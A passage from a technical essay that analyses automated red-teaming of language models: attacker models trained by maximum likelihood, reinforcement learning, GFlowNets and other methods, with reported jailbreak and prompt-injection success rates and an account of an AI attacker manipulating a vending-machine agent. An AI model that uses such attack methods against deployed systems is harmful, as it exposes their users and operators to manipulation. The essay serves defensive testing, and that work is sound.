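A prompt that always fails is certain to survive, while at $\beta=0.05$ a prompt that never fails survives about once in 485 million tries, so the procedure amounts to keeping the failures. If the scores are accurate, the surviving prompts are exact draws from $p^*$, and an attacker can train on them by maximum likelihood without any of the problems above.

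Maximum likelihood needs a sample of failures to learn from, and collecting one takes many queries when failures are rare. If one prompt in 100,000 fails, collecting 3,003 failures takes about 300 million queries, or 35 days at a hundred queries per second. Scoring each prompt on five responses instead of one raises that to nearly six months. This would be expensive, but a well-funded laboratory could afford it. If only one prompt in a billion fails, collecting the same number of failures would take about 950 years, even with one response per prompt.

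The method works when failures are common. In the experiment by Perez and colleagues, 3.7% of half a million generated questions drew offensive replies. At that rate, collecting 3,003 failures takes about 81,000 questions, and there is little reason to use a more sophisticated method unless the rarest modes matter. A mode that accounts for one in 10,000 failures would probably still be missing from the sample. But each time a developer makes failures ten times rarer, filtering needs ten times as many questions to collect the same number of failures.

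### Don't pretrained attackers generalise?

The four-mode example assumes that training on one mode doesn't affect the others, which is arguably untrue of language models. Before an attacker model is trained on known failures, it has already been trained on a lot of text, probably including accounts of people impersonating staff. Fine-tuning it on bereavement stories might make it better at asking airlines for money in general, and so make messages impersonating staff more likely too.

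Something like this happened when Hu and colleagues trained an attacker on nine categories of harm. The attacker also improved on most of the categories they had left out, so the one-in-a-million figure could be far too pessimistic for a real attacker.

Maximum likelihood doesn't control how the attacker generalises beyond the known failures. Suppose two attackers both give 99% of their probability to the known modes, distributed in the same way. One spreads the remaining 1% over staff messages and untranslated questions, and the other over harmless complaints about lost luggage. They have the same training loss, and the same loss on any known failures the tester held out, since those come from the same source. Which attacker we get depends on the starting model and the details of training, and we can't find out which by measuring anything on the known failures.

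Hu and colleagues could check because they had a judge for the omitted categories, but a tester can't do the same for a failure mode that nobody has named. The overfitting in their experiment also suggests that imitating the data more closely can reduce an attacker's breadth.

### One objective, two datasets

Lee and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They fitted the same small attacker by maximum likelihood twice, once to known prompts from public collections and once to prompts that a search had found. Their models are small and old, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparison between the methods is still informative.

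The attacker was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the target in the main comparison was Google's Gemma-2b-it. The judge was Llama Guard, and a prompt counted as successful if the response scored above 0.5. They compared six kinds of attacker:

- GPT-2 after maximum-likelihood fine-tuning on 3,003 harmful prompts from AdvBench and a second public collection
- GPT-2 with five of those prompts in front of it as examples and no training
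- an attacker trained with REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning
- an attacker trained with PPO, a more elaborate form, plus a bonus for novelty, meaning prompts unlike its earlier ones
- a GFlowNet attacker, which learns to write prompts in proportion to their reward instead of only the best one
- their own proposal, an attacker fitted by maximum likelihood to prompts from the GFlowNet search

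For their own method, they trained the GFlowNet attacker for 5,000 steps and scored its new prompts on five responses each. They kept the prompts that scored above 0.7 and were rated sufficiently natural by a language model. Then they went back to the model they had started from and fine-tuned it on those prompts for 1,000 steps.

They generated 1,024 prompts with each attacker and averaged the results over five runs. They also tried the same prompts on ten other targets.

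| Attacker | Success on Gemma-2b-it | Success on the ten other targets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on known prompts | 3.94% | 0.16% to 6.26% |
| Known prompts as examples | 18.31% | 7.71% to 27.31% |
| REINFORCE | 98.45% | 90.81% on one, 0% on nine |
| PPO with novelty | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.57% | 4.48% to 43.64% |
| Fine-tuned on GFlowNet prompts | 85.16% | 22.94% to 77.16% |

The attackers in the first and last rows have the same objective and architecture, but their success rates are 3.94% and 85.16%. Maximum likelihood can evidently train a strong attacker if it is given the right prompts.

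REINFORCE has the highest success rate on Gemma but is nearly useless on the other models except Mistral-7b. It had collapsed to almost identical prompts that happened to work on those two models. This is a good reason not to treat any number in the middle column as a measure of coverage.

The main table's figures for known prompts are not fully reliable, because an appendix to the same paper gives 14.99% instead of 3.94% for fine-tuning on known prompts, and 26.71% instead of 18.31% for using them as examples. Both sets of figures are far below 85.16%. But plain fine-tuning on known prompts scores lower than the GFlowNet attacker in the main table and higher with the appendix figures.

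Lee and colleagues also measured the training time for another target, Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat. REINFORCE took 5 days and 7 hours, PPO with novelty 4 days and 7 hours, and the GFlowNet 1 day and 18 hours. Fine-tuning on the GFlowNet's prompts took a further 2 hours, so finding prompts to imitate took more than 95% of the total time for the two stages.

For Llama-2-7b-chat, the GFlowNet collected 9,021 usable prompts, and the attacker trained on them succeeded 62.71% of the time. PPO with novelty, used in its place, collected none, so there was nothing to fine-tune on. Yun and colleagues later used the same method against four newer targets and got prompts that were useful for safety fine-tuning, so this failure doesn't apply to novelty rewards in general.

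In smaller experiments, Lee and colleagues also report that a larger attacker, Llama-3.2-1B, raised the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 81.05% to 92.71%, with slightly more varied prompts. When they changed $\beta$, the GFlowNet attacker either succeeded often but with similar prompts, or rarely but with varied ones. The fine-tuned attacker was much less sensitive to $\beta$.

### Other explanations for the gap

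The two datasets differed in more than their source. Lee and colleagues had tested every prompt in the second dataset on Gemma and discarded the ones that didn't work, but they describe no such filter for the 3,003 known prompts. The known prompts may still have lacked the modes on which Gemma fails, and the search may have found those modes, but the comparison doesn't establish this.

This filter could explain much of the imitating attacker's success. The GFlowNet attacker succeeded only 11.57% of the time, yet the attacker that imitated its filtered prompts succeeded 85.16% of the time. GPT-2 with five known prompts as examples did better than the GFlowNet attacker, at 18.31%. At that rate, about 16,400 queries would have produced 3,003 working prompts, and an attacker fitted to those might have scored well too. The GFlowNet stage used about 1.6 million responses, if about half of each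 training batch was new, as the published algorithm prescribes. Lee and colleagues don't report results for an attacker fitted to GPT-2's working prompts, so we can't separate the effect of the search from the effect of the filter.

Another of their experiments suggests that the filter matters by itself. They rescored the prompts stored during the search on Gemma against a different target, then repeated the fine-tuning on the ones that worked there. This raised the success rate on the new targets significantly, with no new search.

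The transfer results somewhat support the search. The filter used only Gemma, but the resulting attacker succeeded 22.94% of the time on Llama-2-70b-chat, compared with 7.71% for an attacker given known prompts as examples and 0.16% for one fine-tuned on them. In a separate test, 65% of the prompts from an attacker trained against Llama-2-7b-chat worked on GPT-4o. However, prompts that pass a filter on one model may simply be stronger in general.

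Using known prompts as examples also worked better than fine-tuning on the same prompts. If missing modes were the only problem, both attackers should have done about equally badly. A perfect imitator would succeed on Gemma as often as the 3,003 prompts themselves do, but Lee and colleagues don't report that rate. Perhaps the small model learned the form of a harmful request during its 200 training steps, but not what makes one work. In that case, some of the poor result comes from bad imitation rather than bad data.

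The successful attacker also used known failures. Every attacker except the one with five examples started from a GPT-2 already trained on the 3,003 known prompts. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) describes the same sequence, with supervised fine-tuning to teach the attacker the grammar and structure of an attack, then a GFlowNet. Known failures used this way don't have to represent $p^*$, because they only have to get the attacker to the point where some of its prompts earn a reward.

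The quality of the second dataset also depends on the classifier that judges the responses. When Lee and colleagues replaced Llama Guard with a hate-speech classifier during training against Llama-2-7b-chat, the search returned prompts that the target had refused. One refusal scored 0.90 on the hate-speech classifier and 0.01 on Llama Guard. An attacker that imitates such prompts will reproduce the classifier's false positives.

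### Training the target on the attackers' prompts

Lee and colleagues also trained copies of Gemma-2b-it to refuse 1,024 prompts from each attacker, and then attacked every copy with every attacker. These are the success rates for two of the attackers:

| Gemma-2b-it after training on prompts from | Attacks with known prompts as examples | Attacks from the attacker fine-tuned on GFlowNet prompts |
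|---|---|---|
| no attacker | 18.31% | 85.16% |
| the attacker fine-tuned on known prompts | 18.50% | 92.27% |
| known prompts as examples | 15.18% | 82.50% |
| the GFlowNet attacker | 17.68% | 88.07% |
| the attacker fine-tuned on GFlowNet prompts | 1.68% | 3.75% |

Training Gemma on the searched prompts protected it against attacks in the style of the known prompts, but training it on prompts in that style left it vulnerable to the searched ones. At first sight, this looks like direct evidence about coverage.

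But missing modes can't explain the 15.18%, where the copy trained on prompts in the style of the known ones barely improved against the same attacker that produced those prompts. A more likely explanation is that Gemma already refused about four in five of them, so it had little to learn from the training. The attacker fine-tuned on GFlowNet prompts provided 1,024 prompts that mostly worked, which gave the model much more to learn from. The table therefore has the same weakness as the earlier comparison, because it doesn't separate the effect of how varied the prompts are from the effect of how often they succeed.

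Yun and colleagues repeated part of this on four newer models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Averaged over several kinds of attacker, the models responded safely to 39.59% of attacks without extra training, 55.78% after training on prompts from an attacker fine-tuned on known failures, and 91.00% after training on GFlowNet prompts. The ranking therefore holds on newer models. But Yun and colleagues also add a prompt found by search to the training set only if its score passes a threshold, so their result doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the search either.

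## Can search guided by a reward find what the data lack?

Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples of failures. The attacker writes a prompt, the target responds, the judge scores the response, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely. This training needs only the scores, which a tester can obtain without being able to draw a single prompt from $p^*$. The attacker can therefore find failures that no collection contains, as long as it sometimes writes a prompt that causes one and the judge recognises the failure.

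### The best possible attacker

Write $q$ for the attacker's distribution over prompts. The usual objective is the judge's average score minus a penalty for straying from natural text:

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)]-\beta\,D(q\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

Writing out the divergence lets us put both terms into one average:

$$J(q)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)}\right]$$

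The denominator is the prompt's weight in the failure distribution before we divide by $Z$, so it equals $Z\,p^*(x)$. Substituting gives

$$J(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D(q\,\|\,p^*)$$

The attacker can't change the first term, so $J$ is highest when the divergence is zero, which means $q=p^*$. The attacker doesn't need to know $Z$ to maximize $J$, because $Z$ only adds a constant.

Maximum likelihood lowers $D(p^*\,\|\,q)$, an average over prompts from $p^*$. Training on the reward instead lowers $D(q\,\|\,p^*)$, an average over the attacker's own prompts. This makes the training possible, but it also penalizes the attacker only slightly for missing a mode. In the four-mode airline example, if an attacker matches $p^*$ within the modes it writes and ignores the rest, $D(q\,\|\,p^*)$ is minus the logarithm of the share of $p^*$'s probability in those modes. The last column shows how far $J$ then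 falls below its maximum, on a scale where a prompt that always fails scores 1.

| What the attacker writes | Share of $p^*$ it reaches | Loss in $J$ at $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bereavement stories and mixed fares | 80% | 0.011 |
| Only bereavement stories | 50% | 0.035 |
| Only staff messages | 5% | 0.15 |
| One single prompt | one millionth | 0.69 |

An attacker that misses half of the failure distribution falls only 0.035 short of the best possible result, while one that collapses to a single prompt falls short by twenty times as much. The penalty is therefore much better at preserving variety within a mode than at keeping the attacker from missing whole modes.

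### Why trained attackers still collapse

Real attackers often end up narrower than this, and a weak penalty is one cause. If the prompt's share of $p^*$ stays the same, the single-prompt attacker loses only 0.07 at $\beta=0.005$. A small $\beta$ also narrows $p^*$. At $\beta=0.01$, a prompt that scores 0.99 has 8,100 times the weight of an equally natural prompt that scores 0.90. The collapsed attacker in the experiment by Perez and colleagues also had a weak penalty.

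Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) found in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* that a heavier penalty (a larger $\beta$) made the prompts more varied but much less effective. The penalty keeps the attacker close to a reference model that may be bad at red-teaming.

Collapse also happens because the attacker learns nothing about prompts it doesn't write. Leaving the penalty aside, each training step follows an estimate of this gradient:

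$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

Training weights each prompt by the probability that the attacker writes it. If the attacker writes one staff message in a million prompts, a training run of 5,000 batches with 128 prompts each has only a 47% chance of producing at least one. Each successful bereavement story also makes the attacker more likely to write others, which leaves less probability for all other prompts. Training may therefore never get near the optimum, $p^*$.

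### Rewards for novelty

Hong and colleagues point out that neither the judge's score nor the penalty gives the attacker any reason to write something new. They add terms that do:

$$J(q)+\lambda_E H(q)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[B_i(x)]$$

Here $H(q)$ is the entropy of the attacker's distribution, which increases as its choices become more random. Each $B_i$ is a novelty score, and the $\lambda$s are weights. One novelty score drops when a prompt shares sequences of words with earlier prompts, and another drops when its meaning is close to theirs. The comparison covers everything the attacker has written since training began, so a repeated prompt gets a lower reward than a new one that works equally well.

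In one experiment, GPT-2 with 137 million parameters served as both attacker and target. The attacker added a few words to the beginning of a film review, and a hate-speech classifier scored the target's continuation. With novelty rewards, the attacker drew about as many toxic responses as with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were clearly more varied in wording and meaning. Rewarding variety in the target's responses worked less well, because varied responses can come from prompts the attacker has already tried many times. Against models that follow instructions, novelty rewards improved the success rate and the variety.

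But the extra terms change which attacker is best. If the novelty scores stayed fixed, with $B(x)$ as their weighted sum, the optimum would be

$$q(x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda_E)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)+B(x)}{\beta+\lambda_E}\right)$$

With $\lambda_E=\beta$, the prior enters as its square root, so a prompt that is a million times less natural than another is penalized by only a factor of a thousand. The novelty scores also change with every new prompt, so the optimum keeps changing during training. Hong and colleagues note that a small set of very different prompts counts as diverse even if it leaves out most of the prompts that work.

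### GFlowNets

A GFlowNet keeps $p^*$ as its goal and changes the loss. The usual version for language models, *trajectory balance*, has one extra adjustable number, $Z_\theta$, which serves as an estimate of $Z$. If $w(x)=p_{\text{ref}}(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$ is the weight of a prompt, its loss is

$$L_{\text{TB}}(x)=\big(\log Z_\theta+\log p_\theta(x)-\log w(x)\big)^2$$

The loss is zero when $p_\theta(x)=w(x)/Z_\theta$. If that holds for every possible prompt, $Z_\theta$ must equal $Z$ for the probabilities to add up to one, so the attacker's distribution is $p^*$. The loss is positive for prompts the attacker writes too often or too rarely, so training no longer rewards repeating one successful pattern.

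This can still go wrong. Suppose only two prompts exist, a bereavement story with weight 0.9 and a staff message with weight 0.3. Then $Z$ is 1.2, and the attacker should write the story 75% of the time and the message 25% of the time. Now suppose the attacker writes the staff message once in a million prompts and $Z_\theta$ is 0.9. The loss on the bereavement story is almost zero. The loss on the staff message is 162, but the attacker writes it so rarely that the average loss is 0.00016.

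The formula works for any prompt, whoever wrote it, so researchers also train on stored prompts from earlier in the run. If a staff message were stored, training would produce the loss of 162 each time it used that message. Storing prompts keeps the attacker from forgetting a mode, but it can't supply one the search has never found.

### Stable-GFlowNet

The estimate of $Z$ is also hard to learn. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, a team from the South Korean university KAIST and the company Naver describes a test on designing molecules, with ten billion possibilities. Trajectory balance failed to converge when the estimate started at 0, and only began to converge when it started at 10. The team therefore compares prompts in pairs, which makes $Z$ cancel:

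$$L(x_1,x_2)=\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x_1)}{p_\theta(x_2)}-\log\frac{w(x_1)}{w(x_2)}\right)^2$$

The team proves that the average loss is zero only if the attacker writes every prompt in proportion to its weight. The proof assumes that the attacker gives every prompt some probability. Language models meet this condition, but it helps little in practice. In the two-prompt example, a pair containing both prompts again has a loss of 162, but only two pairs in a million contain both. The average loss is therefore 0.0003, so training has almost nothing to correct.

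The team also skips pairs whose scores are nearly equal, because small differences may be due to chance, and replaces the prior $p_{\text{ref}}$ with a cutoff. A prompt gets no reward if its least likely words are too improbable, because judges tend to score gibberish at around 0.2 to 0.3, which attackers exploit. Among the prompts that pass, natural wording earns no extra weight, so the attacker targets a different failure distribution from $p^*$.

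The main test used a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker from Alibaba's Qwen family against a target of the same size. The team generated 1,024 prompts with each attacker, counted those whose responses scored above 0.5, and clustered the successful prompts by meaning.

| Attacker | Success rate | Clusters of successful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on known prompts | 0.23% | 2 |
| PPO | 91.70% | 3 |
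| PPO with novelty rewards | 36.75% | 4 |
| GFlowNet with trajectory balance | 93.75% | 18 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.36% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55% | 134 |

PPO and Stable-GFlowNet have almost the same success rate, but the PPO attacker found three clusters and Stable-GFlowNet found 134. Novelty rewards cut PPO's success rate by more than half and added one cluster, which is within the variation between trials.

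The cluster counts depend on the success rate, though. Jailbreak-R1, an attacker that other researchers trained against eight other models, succeeded only about 75 times, so almost every success formed its own cluster. It would have needed nearly 13,000 attempts to get as many successes as Stable-GFlowNet, and might then have reached more clusters.

Removing $Z$ also explains less of the improvement than the name suggests. The biggest gain came from changing the reward. With trajectory balance, replacing the prior in the reward with the cutoff raised the number of clusters from 14 to 67. Switching to pairs then raised it to 108, and skipping close pairs raised it to 121.

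The team got better evidence of coverage by training the target to refuse one attacker's prompts and then attacking it with the other's. After training on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts, the target still failed on 22.53% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts. After training on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, it failed on 0.03% of the ordinary GFlowNet's. Stable-GFlowNet had evidently found nearly everything the ordinary GFlowNet found, as well as modes that the ordinary one missed.

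The results still vary a lot between training runs. Against a Llama model that neither attacker had trained on, Stable-GFlowNet had a success rate of 15%, with a reported spread of 17 points, and the ordinary GFlowNet had a success rate of 32%, with a spread of 32 points.

### Investigator models

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, give the attacker a specific response $y$ and train it to write a prompt $x$ that produces it. They call this attacker an investigator and train it in three stages:

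1. They send ordinary prompts to the target, record the responses, and fine-tune the investigator to work out the prompt from the response. Running the target forwards is easy, so they can make a million such pairs, and none has to be a failure.
2. The investigator writes several prompts for each desired response. They compare the prompts in pairs and train the investigator to prefer whichever makes the response more probable.
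3. They repeat the preference training several times, each time subtracting a penalty for prompts that the earlier rounds would probably have written. The final attacker is a mixture of all the rounds.

The objective includes one term for randomness and one for fluency. If both have a weight of 1, the best investigator follows

$$p(x\mid y)\propto p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

This is the probability that $x$ was the prompt, given that the target responded with $y$. It has the same form as $p^*$ with $\beta=1$, with the target's probability of the prompt as the prior and $\log p(y\mid x)$ as the score.

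With preference training alone, the investigator often came to rely on one strategy. In some runs, it mostly told the target to repeat the desired text. The penalty discouraged such prompts, and in later rounds the investigator found other approaches, such as opening with a summary that leads naturally to the text.

Li and colleagues tested this on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. For each request they took the best of 25 prompts.

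| Training stage | Success rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised pairs | 42% | 0.33 |
| Preference training | 98% | 0.30 |
| Round 2, with penalty | 88% | 0.29 |
| Round 3, with penalty | 80% | 0.39 |
| Round 4, with penalty | 86% | 0.55 |
| Mixture of all rounds | 98% | 2.08 |

Each round was fairly narrow, but the mixture had seven times the entropy of preference training without a lower success rate. The gains were smaller when the investigator's task was to elicit common misconceptions from the target, where the success rate was 81.7% after the supervised stage and 85.2% for the mixture. Pooling the prompts from three separate rounds raised it to 93%, but used 75 prompts per misconception instead of 25. Rounds after the first few added little, and too much preference training within a round made results much worse.

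The starting data also mattered. For the harmful requests, the supervised pairs came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that may include attacks by users. When Li and colleagues used a synthetic collection instead, the investigator still succeeded on all 50 requests against Llama 3.1 8B, but the share of requests for which its prompts also worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 26% to 0%. Much of the transfer to Claude may therefore have depended on known attacks in WildChat, though the two collections differ in other ways and 50 requests is a small test.

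An investigator also needs someone to describe the behaviour it should look for. It can find an unexpected route to a failure that testers have named, but nothing directs it towards failures they haven't named.

### When every attack fails

Reward-guided search needs some successes to learn from, and it may not find any against a robust target. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls this the cold-start problem. The paper studies *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the target will read while doing a task, such as a web page.

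Their training method has the attacker write $K$ prompts for the same task and compares each result with the group's average. If all the prompts succeed or all of them fail, every result equals the average, and the attacker learns nothing from the group. If each prompt succeeds with probability $s$, the chance that a group teaches something is

$$1-s^K-(1-s)^K$$

If an attacker samples prompts in groups of eight, the chance that a group contains at least one success is 57% when one prompt in ten succeeds, but only 0.8% when one in a thousand does. When one in a million succeeds, the attacker would need about 125,000 groups on average to get one that contains a success.

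The formula is symmetrical, so an attacker that succeeds 99.9% of the time also learns from only 0.8% of its groups. This makes collapse hard to undo, because once an attacker has found a pattern that nearly always works, the judge's scores give it almost no further information, even if other modes exist.

Yin and colleagues trained a small attacker directly against two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra, but it failed on every test case, even with ten attempts at each. They then trained it on a weaker model, then on Luna, and then on Terra. With ten attempts per case, it now succeeded in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. Direct training had therefore failed because the attacker never started learning, not because the targets were safe.

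The intermediate targets had to be close enough together. Without the Luna stage, the success rate against Terra was 1.6%. When training started with a different weak model, the success rate against Luna fell from 87.5% to 1.4%, because Luna blocked nearly everything the attacker had learned. Yin and colleagues therefore check that the attacker sometimes succeeds against the next target before training against it.

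With this approach, the attacker reaches a robust target through attacks that also work, at least occasionally, on the weaker models before it. It would therefore probably miss a failure that only Terra has and that looks nothing like the weaker models' failures.

### GPT-Red

At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues kept the search moving in a different way, by training GPT-Red, which started as a copy of GPT-5.5, against many target models that were learning at the same time. In a typical exercise, GPT-Red can change one thing the target will read, such as an email or a search result, and can test drafts on the target before submitting a final attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds within the rules, and the target earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task.

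With this set-up, $r(x)$ changes during training. As the targets learn to resist one kind of attack, the reward for it falls, and other kinds become relatively more rewarding. In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the target learned to resist its current attack, and the attacker then switched to a different one. Attackers that trained against an unchanging target did worse against other models and were more likely to collapse. Attackers also often collapsed when they trained against just one target, even one that was learning, so Wallace and colleagues added more targets.

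GPT-Red found a class of attack that was new to the OpenAI team, which is the clearest sign that its search went beyond existing data. This class appeared only late in GPT-Red's training, after simpler attacks. An outside group discovered it independently at about the same time. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 extensively to resist manipulation, but without attacks from a strong automated attacker, and GPT-5.1 withstood only 5.2% of attacks of this class. So the earlier training data had lacked a kind of attack that succeeded against the model almost every time.

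GPT-Red also did well in scenarios outside its training. In scenarios from a 2025 public competition, it found more successful attacks on GPT-5.1 than the human participants had. On ten internal data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones and then stalled, while GPT-Red continued to make progress. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it also for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

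Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. This is plausible because the designers choose what GPT-Red may change and what counts as success, and it gets no reward for a failure outside those choices. It has also had less training on images, long conversations and requests for prohibited content. The claim that its attacks are diverse is based mainly on people reading examples, not on a count of modes.

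### Goals the attacker has not trained on

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) examined how far an attacker's skill carries over to kinds of failure that its reward never covered. They trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker at NVIDIA on one set of goals and tested it on another. The goals came from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, and the attacker received each one as a written description. During training, a language model judged success using a list of criteria that another model had written. For the unseen goals, garak's own detectors, which are mostly simple programs, judged success.

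| Goals | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 33.89% | 85% |
| Unseen | 20.87% | 29.35% |

Training raised the success rate by 51 percentage points on the goals it covered and by 8 on the others. Because the judges differ, the gap doesn't measure generalisation alone. For some unseen goals, the success rate was zero before and after training. The automatically written instructions had drifted so far from the original goal that the attacker was no longer attempting what the detector checked for.

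Other results still suggest that the attacker specialised. For some unseen goals, success peaked early and then fell while performance on the training goals kept improving. Padmakumar and colleagues picked their best attacker by its performance on the training goals. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on unseen goals. A tester who can compare attackers only on known goals could therefore pick the wrong one for finding unknown failures.

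Training didn't make the attacks more diverse either. On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers. Adding a reward for diversity sometimes improved both diversity and success on unseen goals, but it made training less stable, and some runs collapsed completely.

### Searching one technique at a time

Even a search that can write any prompt may neglect large areas. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test by Google in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker was restricted to one technique, the model withstood it in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, so it missed an attack it could have written in at least 24% of scenarios.

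This matters because a target is only as robust as its weakest point. Suppose $R_c$ is the share of scenarios in which a target withstands the best attacks of class $c$. If a test covers only the classes in a set $S$, out of a larger set $C$, then

$$\min_{c\in S}R_c\;\ge\;\min_{c\in C}R_c$$

A test that leaves out the weakest class makes the target look safer than it is, and the attack success rate doesn't reveal the omission. Damianakis and Psounis cite ASPIRE, another red-teaming system. When it only refined attacks that already worked, it had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. When it only explored, its success rate was 40.0%, but it found 81 distinct vulnerabilities.

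Damianakis and Psounis's own system, AutoPI, works through a published list of prompt-injection techniques, which has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, a language model writes one attack per sub-technique, and attacks that fail are rewritten using a judge's comments. The attacker needs no training, so it has no cold start and can't collapse in the usual way. The search normally stops at the first success in each scenario. Coverage is the share of techniques that succeed at least once across all scenarios.

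AutoPI succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B with more than 90% of the techniques on the list, while no rival attacker exceeded 65%. But the attacker by Yin and colleagues broke the most scenarios when every method had the same computing budget, so a tester who compared only success rates would have preferred it.

AutoPI has an advantage on coverage, because the list of techniques that guides its search also defines coverage. Damianakis and Psounis reduce this advantage by labelling every attack from its text alone, whatever technique the attacker intended, and by adding a measure of variety that doesn't use the list. But an attacker's coverage still doesn't depend on whether it finds techniques that aren't on the list.

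Attackers can also do more with known techniques than the list covers. A typical hand-written attack combines three techniques, while AutoPI specifies one sub-technique at a time. Choosing three different sub-techniques from 132 gives about 375,000 combinations, which Damianakis and Psounis leave for future work.

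## Does training a model on known failures protect it from unknown ones?

After testers find prompts that cause failures, the usual next step is to train the target model on them. An airline that does this hopes its model will stop inventing refund rules, even in situations the testers never tried. Whether it does depends on what the model learns from the examples, and the training objective doesn't determine what that is.

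### What safety fine-tuning optimises

Safety fine-tuning applies maximum likelihood to the target. For $n$ failure prompts $x_i$ with safe responses $z_i$, it adjusts the target's parameters $\phi$ to lower the loss

$$L(\phi)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\phi(z_i\mid x_i)$$

A low loss guarantees that the target usually gives the safe responses to the training prompts. The average probability of those responses is at least $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the loss, so at a loss of 0.05 the target gives some other response to these prompts at most 5% of the time. The loss is computed only from the training prompts, so it puts no limit on how often the target fails on other prompts.

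In the four-mode airline example, suppose the training set covers bereavement stories and mixed fares, which make up 80% of $p^*$, and that every failure prompt used to fail every time. If the covered prompts now fail 5% of the time, a prompt drawn from the original $p^*$ fails between 4% and 24% of the time. The rate is 4% if the model has learned to check any refund rule against the written policy before stating it, and 24% if it has only learned to recite the right answer to two kinds of question. As with attacker models, both cases can produce the same training loss and the same results on more failures of the known kinds.

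The formula also leaves out harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would have a low loss but be useless. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns of a milder version of this problem, in which developers may train a system to recognise the form of a *jailbreak* (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) and reject anything in that form, even when the request is benign. A fall in the attack success rate therefore means little unless we also know how well the model still handles harmless prompts.

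### Active Attacks

The *Active Attacks* method of Yun and colleagues makes safety fine-tuning part of the search:

1. An attacker trained with a GFlowNet objective searches for failures, and every prompt that scores above a threshold goes into a collection.
2. At regular intervals, the researchers use the collection for safety fine-tuning of the target.
3. They replace the attacker with a fresh copy of the model it started from and empty its store of past prompts.
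4. The new attacker searches for failures in the retrained target, and the cycle repeats.
5. After the last round, they fit an attacker by maximum likelihood to the prompts from all the rounds. They use 1,024 of its prompts to train the final target, so that no single round dominates.

The retraining in step 2 changes the failure distribution. If a prompt's failure rate drops from 1 to 0, its weight at $\beta=0.05$ falls by a factor of 485 million. Suppose the airline's four modes have shares of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and each round of training removes the largest one. If we ignore harmless prompts, the share of staff messages, the smallest mode, rises from 5% to 10%, then to 25%, and then to nearly 100%.

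Resetting the attacker matters because the old one has specialised in bereavement stories, which no longer earn reward, and hardly ever writes the staff messages that would. A fresh copy writes staff messages as often as an ordinary language model does. The loop removes competition from easier modes, but a mode that an ordinary language model almost never writes stays just as hard to find.

The loop also depends on how far safety fine-tuning generalises. It is useful when training fixes a whole failure mode but not similar ones. If the target learned to refuse only the exact wordings in the collection, the next attacker could rephrase the same bereavement stories and be rewarded again. If training instead taught the target to check every refund rule, the second round would find nothing and the loop would be unnecessary.

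Partially fixing a failure mode can also make the search less likely to find it. If training lowers the failure rate of bereavement stories only to 0.5, their weight at $\beta=0.05$ falls by a factor of 22,000. The next attacker will rarely generate them while stronger modes remain, even though the model still fails on half of them.

### The defence rates

Yun and colleagues tested the method on four small targets, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They trained a copy of each target on 1,024 prompts from each of six attackers, and then attacked every copy with all six. The *defence rate* is the share of attack prompts to which the target responds safely. These are averages over the four targets:

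| Target trained on prompts from | All six attackers | Attacker fitted to known failures | GFlowNet attacker | Active Attacks attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attacker | 39.59% | 98.45% | 3.45% | 11.25% |
| the attacker fitted to known failures | 55.78% | 99.28% | 25.63% | 23.32% |
| the GFlowNet attacker | 91.00% | 99.65% | 97.89% | 71.86% |
| the Active Attacks attacker | 99.71% | 99.83% | 99.76% | 99.56% |

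The full loop gives the best protection in every column. For the Qwen target, the periodic retraining added only 1 hour 18 minutes to a GFlowNet run of 22.5 hours.

The averages in the first column make the untreated targets look more robust than they are, because two of the six attackers hardly work. One is fine-tuned on known failures and the other uses them as examples. Without these two, the average defence rates in the four rows are about 10%, 34%, 87% and 99.7%.

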